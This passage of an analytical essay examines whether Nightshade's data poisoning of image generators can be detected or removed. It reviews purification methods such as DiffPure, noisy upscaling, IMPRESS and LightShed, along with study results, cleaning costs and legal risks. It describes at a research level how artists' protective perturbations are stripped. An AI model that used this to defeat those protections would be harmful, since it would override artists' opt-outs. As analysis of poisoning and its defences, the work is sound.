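Nightshade's developers respond that artists who use the tool don't want companies to train on their work, so a company that detects a poisoned picture and drops it is doing what the artist wants.

This is a good argument for an individual artist. Unlike robots.txt, Nightshade creates a risk for companies that ignore it, and the perturbation stays in the picture when other people repost it.

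But the University of Chicago's own user guide advises against labelling treated pictures, on the view that poison has failed if trainers filter it out. If artists only wanted their pictures dropped from the training data, a label would achieve that more easily than a hidden perturbation, at least with companies that filter.

The two positions make sense for different aims. One is to keep a particular artist's pictures out of training, and a detector helps with that. The other is to make unlicensed scraping so risky that companies change their behaviour towards all artists. This won't work if companies can easily find the poisoned pictures, because they can drop them and go on taking everyone else's.

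The tool could still put some pressure on companies that detect and remove poisoned images, if enough artists in one field used it. A generator trained without most of the recent fantasy paintings would draw fantasy worse, and a company that wanted to do better would have to negotiate with the painters. Like a boycott, this would require a large share of the field, far more than the 2% needed for a successful poisoning.

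The opt-out argument also assumes that a company will drop any poisoned image it detects, but nothing obliges it to. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster warned that companies may still train on artists' images without permission, even if the artists have used Nightshade. A company that can clean the images it detects has no technical reason to leave them out, so detection would only help it find the ones to clean.

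## Can the poison be removed

A trainer can purify a poisoned image by processing it to remove the perturbation, then train on it instead of dropping it. In that case, the artist has neither harmed the model nor kept the image out of its training data.

Purification also reduces the harm done by a detector's false positives. If a detector wrongly flags a grainy photograph, filtering removes it from the training data, while purification may only blur it a little. A trainer who purifies flagged pictures can therefore use a more sensitive detector than one who discards them.

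Researchers have good evidence that purification works against Glaze, Mist and other tools that protect individual artists. For Nightshade the evidence is thin.

### How purification works

DiffPure, which Wu and colleagues tried on their own poison, buries the perturbation in noise and has a diffusion model redraw the picture. The noisy version of a poisoned image is

√a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · n

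where n is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the noise increases. The model then removes the noise in steps. Where noise has covered the picture, the model fills in what ordinary pictures usually contain, and they don't usually contain perturbations.

The noise alone does not erase the perturbation. Suppose a tool changed each of a picture's 786,432 colour values by 2% of the range from black to white. A program given the pattern could almost always detect it until the noise on each value was about four times the full black-to-white range, and by then most of the picture's detail would be gone. At lower noise levels the perturbation is still there, and removing it depends on the model treating it as noise, so the method is not guaranteed to work. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the artist's picture, which the model has to replace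 with invented detail.

Noisy upscaling, a variant by Hönig and colleagues, adds noise to a picture and then runs the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a model for enlarging pictures. The Glaze group had already tested its tool against JPEG compression followed by upscaling, and reported that the protection held. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler magnified compression marks. Its developers had trained it on pictures with random noise added, so Hönig's group replaced the compression with noise, and the method worked. The Glaze Project compares the process to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a diffusion model fill in the holes.

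IMPRESS, the first purification method aimed at artists' tools, starts from a different observation. A Glazed picture changes more than an untouched one when an encoder compresses it and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, explain that the method looks for a further small change, η, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

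‖(x + δ + η) − D(Φ(x + δ + η))‖²

IMPRESS tries to remove the poison by adjusting a picture until it changes little when Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes it, while LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, limits the visible change. A picture that passes this test may still differ from the unpoisoned original. A blurred picture, for example, would probably also pass, because it has little fine detail to lose. Nightshade's poison should produce a large error for IMPRESS to reduce, because a poisoned picture of a dog ought to come out of the decoder looking partly like a cat, but no one appears to have tried IMPRESS on it.

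LightShed subtracts its estimate of the perturbation, δ̂, from the picture, which leaves x + (δ − δ̂). This should preserve more of the artist's own pixels than redrawing does. However, the size of δ − δ̂ is a poor guide to how harmful it is, because an encoder is much more sensitive to some patterns than to others. Removing 90% of the perturbation could leave the part that causes most of the damage.

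The method that takes the least skill is to ask a general image-editing model to denoise the picture. Pleimling and colleagues did this with four open models and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The open models compress the picture into a latent, which discards some fine detail. All five models have learned from huge collections what clean pictures look like. Unlike LightShed, which needs example pictures from the tool it attacks, an image editor needs no information about the tool.

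### Results for Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Hönig and colleagues judged each removal method by how well a model could imitate the artist afterwards. They took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and treated them with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth at the settings that gave the strongest protection. They then cleaned the pictures in four ways: with noise alone, with DiffPure, with noisy upscaling, and with IMPRESS++, their extension of IMPRESS. For each combination of artist, protection tool and cleaning method, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cleaned pictures and generated images from ten prompts.

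Online raters compared each image with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. Five judged which image had higher quality, and five judged which fitted the artist's style better. A score of 50% means raters chose the two equally often, so the protection had no effect, while a score near 0% means the protection worked. The figures below average the votes on quality and style.

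| Removal method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Noise alone | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| IMPRESS++ | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| DiffPure | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Best of the four for each image | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Noisy upscaling nearly undid all three protections, and IMPRESS++, the most complicated method, did no better than simpler ones. Removal explains less of the Glaze result than the table might suggest, because Glaze's protection was already weak with this fine-tuning script. Noisy upscaling raised its score by only 14 points, compared with 29 for Mist.

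The last row compares the best of the mimic's four attempts at each image with the baseline's single attempt, which favors the mimic. Hönig and colleagues describe these best-of-four imitations as indistinguishable from the baseline for most artists. But if all four methods worked perfectly and raters voted at random, choosing the image with the most votes and then counting those same votes would give a score of about 66%. The actual scores are well below that. They show that a mimic who tries all four methods can get good imitations, but they are not evidence that the perturbations are gone.

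Results also varied widely between artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 21% for one contemporary artist and 56% for another. The lowest scores tended to be for artists the model imitated badly even from unprotected work, so a low score does not always mean good protection.

The raters were online workers, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. Artists might have spotted flaws that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues reply that buyers of digital art are often not artists either, and an artist can still lose work to an imitation that satisfies those buyers.

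### LightShed on Nightshade

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed can remove Nightshade's perturbation as well as detect it. They call the removal effective in their abstract and on the project page, but neither source gives a success rate for removal or mentions training a generator on the cleaned pictures. The 99.98% figure that appears beside the claim is a detection rate. Martin and colleagues later ran LightShed on Nightshade pictures to study how the detector works, but they did not train a generator.

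The best way to check whether cleaning has removed the poison is to train a model on the cleaned pictures. Looking at them proves very little, because Nightshade's pictures are supposed to look normal, and a cleaned picture that looks normal could still have features partway between a dog's and a cat's. A direct test would be to poison a few hundred dog pictures, clean them, add them to a training set, and then prompt the trained model for a dog.

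### Results for general image editors

Pleimling and colleagues ran eight case studies on six protections, three of which are watermarks. None of the six is Nightshade or Glaze. The image-editing models worked well against most of them. FLUX cut the detection rate for one watermark from 100% to 26%, and the open model Stable Diffusion 3 defeated UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces, on 78% of pictures.

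They did worst against VINE, a watermark that uses broad, low-frequency patterns. After FLUX redrew the pictures, a detector still found 88% of the marks. This suggests that protection made of broad patterns might survive redrawing. However, VINE's marks were concentrated at the edges of the picture, and cropping away 0.7% of the image reduced detection to 7%.

In one of the three case studies on Mist, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings carrying Mist's perturbation. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three style predictions for 1.3% of the generated images. This rose to 48% when the team first cleaned the paintings with INSIGHT, a specialised method, and to 75% when they used FLUX instead. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was CLIP's top prediction for only 4% of the images. The main results include no score for a model trained on unprotected Van Goghs, so it is hard to tell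 how much of the style the cleaning restored.

The other two studies compare image editors with LightShed and noisy upscaling on one subject, cats. The researchers treated 100 cat photographs with Mist, cleaned them, and divided them into sets of five. They used each set for textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and trains only a made-up word to stand for what the pictures show. People then judged pairs of generated images by quality and by how well they depicted a cat.

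Raters preferred the results of GPT-4o's cleaning to those of LightShed and noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the question. They judged more than 80% of the GPT-4o images to be better depictions of a cat than images based on unprotected photographs. LightShed failed to restore clean quality, and raters preferred the images based on unprotected photographs to LightShed's in over 85% of pairs.

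The panels were small, with fifteen people comparing the cleaned and uncleaned results with the unprotected ones, and six comparing GPT-4o with its two rivals. If the researchers divided the pairs evenly, each comparison used about 20 pairs of images, with three votes on each. The preferences for GPT-4o are too lopsided to be due to chance, but they may not hold for other subjects, and certainly not for paintings, where the brushwork matters.

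A more serious problem is that raters showed no significant preference between images based on unprotected photographs and images based on uncleaned Mist photographs. Either Mist had little effect in this test or the sample was too small to show it. If Mist had little effect, LightShed had little protection to remove, and LightShed's poor score probably reflects damage it did to the photographs. In that case, the study is better evidence that LightShed can damage pictures than that it leaves Mist's perturbation in place.

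GPT-4o succeeds for a similar reason. It redraws a picture so thoroughly that the result can look better than the original, and a redrawn cat is easier to learn from. Redrawing could erase the brushwork that a mimic wants to copy from one painter, but that would not matter to a company that only wants its generator to draw cats.

### Does the evidence carry over to base models?

The table lists what each method has been tested against. Only Nightshade targets the base model, and the last column shows how large the tests on the other tools were.

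| Method | Nightshade | Protections against fine-tuning | Cleaned pictures per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | No known test | Glaze, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth | 18 |
| DiffPure | No known test | Glaze, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth | 18 |
| Noisy upscaling | No known test | Glaze, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth | 18; 5 in the cat study |
| IMPRESS | No known test | Glaze | One artist's work |
| IMPRESS++ | No known test | Glaze, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth | 18 |
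| LightShed | Reported as effective, without a success rate | Glaze, Mist | 5 in the cat study |
| Image editors | No known test | Mist | 19 paintings; 5 in the cat study |

The results for Glaze probably apply to Nightshade too. Both tools move a picture's latent towards that of another image, with similar limits on the visible change, so a method that restores the latent of a Glazed painting should do something similar for a Nightshade picture. The trainer of a base model can also accept a lower-quality cleaned picture than a mimic can, because a model can still learn what a dog looks like from a picture in which the fur is slightly smeared.

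Other differences favour the poison. Nightshade moves a picture towards a different subject, which may be a larger shift than Glaze's change of style. Any poison that survives the cleaning is also likely to have a consistent effect, since it all pushes "dog" towards the same subject. A fine-tuning run on eighteen pictures is too small to show whether faint traces in thousands of pictures would add up.

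The nearest evidence comes from experiments on related problems. Wu and colleagues used DiffPure on pictures meant to fool a captioning model, and nearly all the captions were correct again. However, their poison targets a different encoder from the one that artists' tools target.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* criticises regenerating the pictures as slow, because whole datasets have to be processed, and describes a defence that changes the training instead. The trainer compresses each picture as a JPEG, trains only at steps with a lot of noise, where the poison has little effect, and ignores the parts of the picture that don't show the subject. This outperformed earlier defences against six poisons, but only in textual inversion. The trainer of a base model could not skip the vulnerable steps, because the model passes through every noise level when it generates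 a picture and so has to be trained at all of them.

One experiment trained a model on Nightshade images with a defence in place, though the defence does not remove the poison from the images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) presents SRL-VAE, an encoder built to withstand small changes to a picture. The researchers fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and varied the share of Nightshade images among them. The attack worked even at a low share when the model used the usual Stable Diffusion encoder, but the model resisted it when it used SRL-VAE.

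This suggests that preventing the shift in features is enough to protect the generator, and a good purifier would also prevent it, in a different way. But 10,000 pictures is a small update, even compared with those in the Nightshade experiments. The poison may also have been made for the usual encoder, and Nightshade's developers could aim a later version at SRL-VAE if companies adopted it.

### What cleaning leaves in the training data

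In the formula for a concept's training pairs, the poisoned part is ε_c·T#S_c, where S_c is the tool users' pictures before treatment and T is the tool. If U is the purifier and the trainer applies it only to poisoned images, the data become

P″_c = (1 − ε_c)·R_c + ε_c·U#T#S_c

A perfect purifier would turn U#T#S_c back into S_c, giving the trainer exactly the data they would have had without the tool. Purification could therefore restore the ink-wash dragons that a perfect detector would remove.

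Real purifiers only get near S_c. If the features of a cleaned picture are on average a distance r from those of its original, the Wasserstein distance between the cleaned and unpoisoned datasets is at most ε_c·r. Before cleaning, the limit was ε_c·m, where m is roughly the distance from a dog's features to a cat's.

Very different outcomes can produce the same average. Suppose r is a tenth of m. The purifier may have restored nine pictures in ten and failed completely on the tenth. The contamination rate would then fall from 2% to 0.2%, and by the 2% rule artists would need ten times as many poisoned images, about 56,000 for "fantasy". Or every picture may still be a tenth of the way to a cat. The 2% rule does not cover this case, because the experiments behind it used full-strength poison. A picture of a dog with a faint trace of cat is probably harmless, but no one has trained a model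 on thousands of them.

Part of r comes from the purifier's changes to the art, not from the poison. These changes are likely to be worst for unusual work, because a diffusion model fills gaps with what is common. The ink-wash dragons, for example, may come out looking more like ordinary dragons.

The damage from purification matters much more if the trainer has no detector and purifies every picture. If 2% of the pictures are poisoned, there are 49 clean ones for each poisoned one, and the purifier degrades all the clean ones too, as DiffPure did in tests by Wu and colleagues.

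Cleaning the whole dataset would also be very expensive. In those tests, DiffPure took about 45 seconds per picture on one graphics card. At that speed, 600 million pictures would take 7.5 million graphics-card hours, fifty times as many as it took to train the first Stable Diffusion. That model's training cost implies a price of $4 an hour, so cleaning would cost about five cents per picture, or $30 million in total.

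With a detector, the cost of cleaning depends on how many images are poisoned. Cleaning 200,000 would cost around $10,000, and cleaning 50 million around $2.5 million. Subtracting the perturbation should cost even less, because LightShed has already estimated it by the time it flags an image. GPT-4o is probably too expensive at this scale. Pleimling and colleagues used it on only some of their images because of its price.

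### A false sense of security?

Hönig and colleagues conclude that the tools give artists "a false sense of security". TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) makes the same criticism in almost the same words.

Since the first attack on Glaze, its developers have disputed the evidence that its protection can be removed. In their response to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues object that it had been tested on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles base models can already imitate. When the Glaze group ran IMPRESS on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the resulting imitations had obvious flaws. IMPRESS also did poorly on the smooth surfaces in paintings by Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, and it blurred pictures that had not been Glazed.

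They also object that IMPRESS measured success by using CLIP to check whether an imitation belonged to the right genre, since even a very bad cubist painting counts as cubism. The objection is sound and applies equally to the Van Gogh test by Pleimling and colleagues. However, the response has its own weakness, because it relies on sample images and gives no success rates.

Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. They used human raters, and they answered the claim that removal works only on famous painters by including living artists. Noisy upscaling scored 43.5% for living artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

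The Glaze Project replied to Hönig and colleagues that noisy upscaling destroys the art along with the perturbation, particularly in faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. The team first tested this with its own version of the attack, then later ran the original code and acknowledged that it produced better images. The objection probably still holds for heavily textured styles, but judging by the raters' votes, the loss seems small for most artists.

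Smooth pictures are hard to clean with IMPRESS, which has to find a tiny correction that restores an exact smooth surface. They are easy to clean with noisy upscaling because it can generate a new surface. Poisoning tools therefore give cartoonists less protection, even though they leave more visible marks on their work.

It is harder to judge how well artists understand the risk. The Glaze Project promises to be open about its tools' limits, but its question-and-answer page describes IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as the two known attacks on Glaze, leaving out LightShed.

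The criticism that these tools give artists a false sense of security applies more to Glaze than to Nightshade, whose developers don't recommend it for hiding a style. But purification can still harm artists who use Nightshade as an opt-out, because it lets a company keep their pictures.

Shan and Nightshade's other developers present it mainly as a deterrent. It could work as one even if it can be broken, as long as it makes ignoring artists more expensive than paying them. On the figures above, it seems unlikely to do that. Few artists would sell a licence for five cents, and a company that doesn't need a particular picture can drop it for even less.

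Making sure the cleaning worked would cost the company more than the cleaning itself. Without published tests on Nightshade, it might find out only after paying for a training run, and even then it might not notice a damaged rare concept. That doubt probably deters companies more than the processing cost does, though one convincing retraining experiment could remove it.

Purification may also carry a legal risk. In their response to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues point to Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. They think Glazing a picture probably counts as such a measure and as an explicit opt-out, but they treat the law's application as an open question. A court might well disagree, since anyone can still view a Glazed picture. If a court did agree, a company that had deliberately cleaned artists' pictures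 would be in a worse legal position than one that had left them out of its training data.
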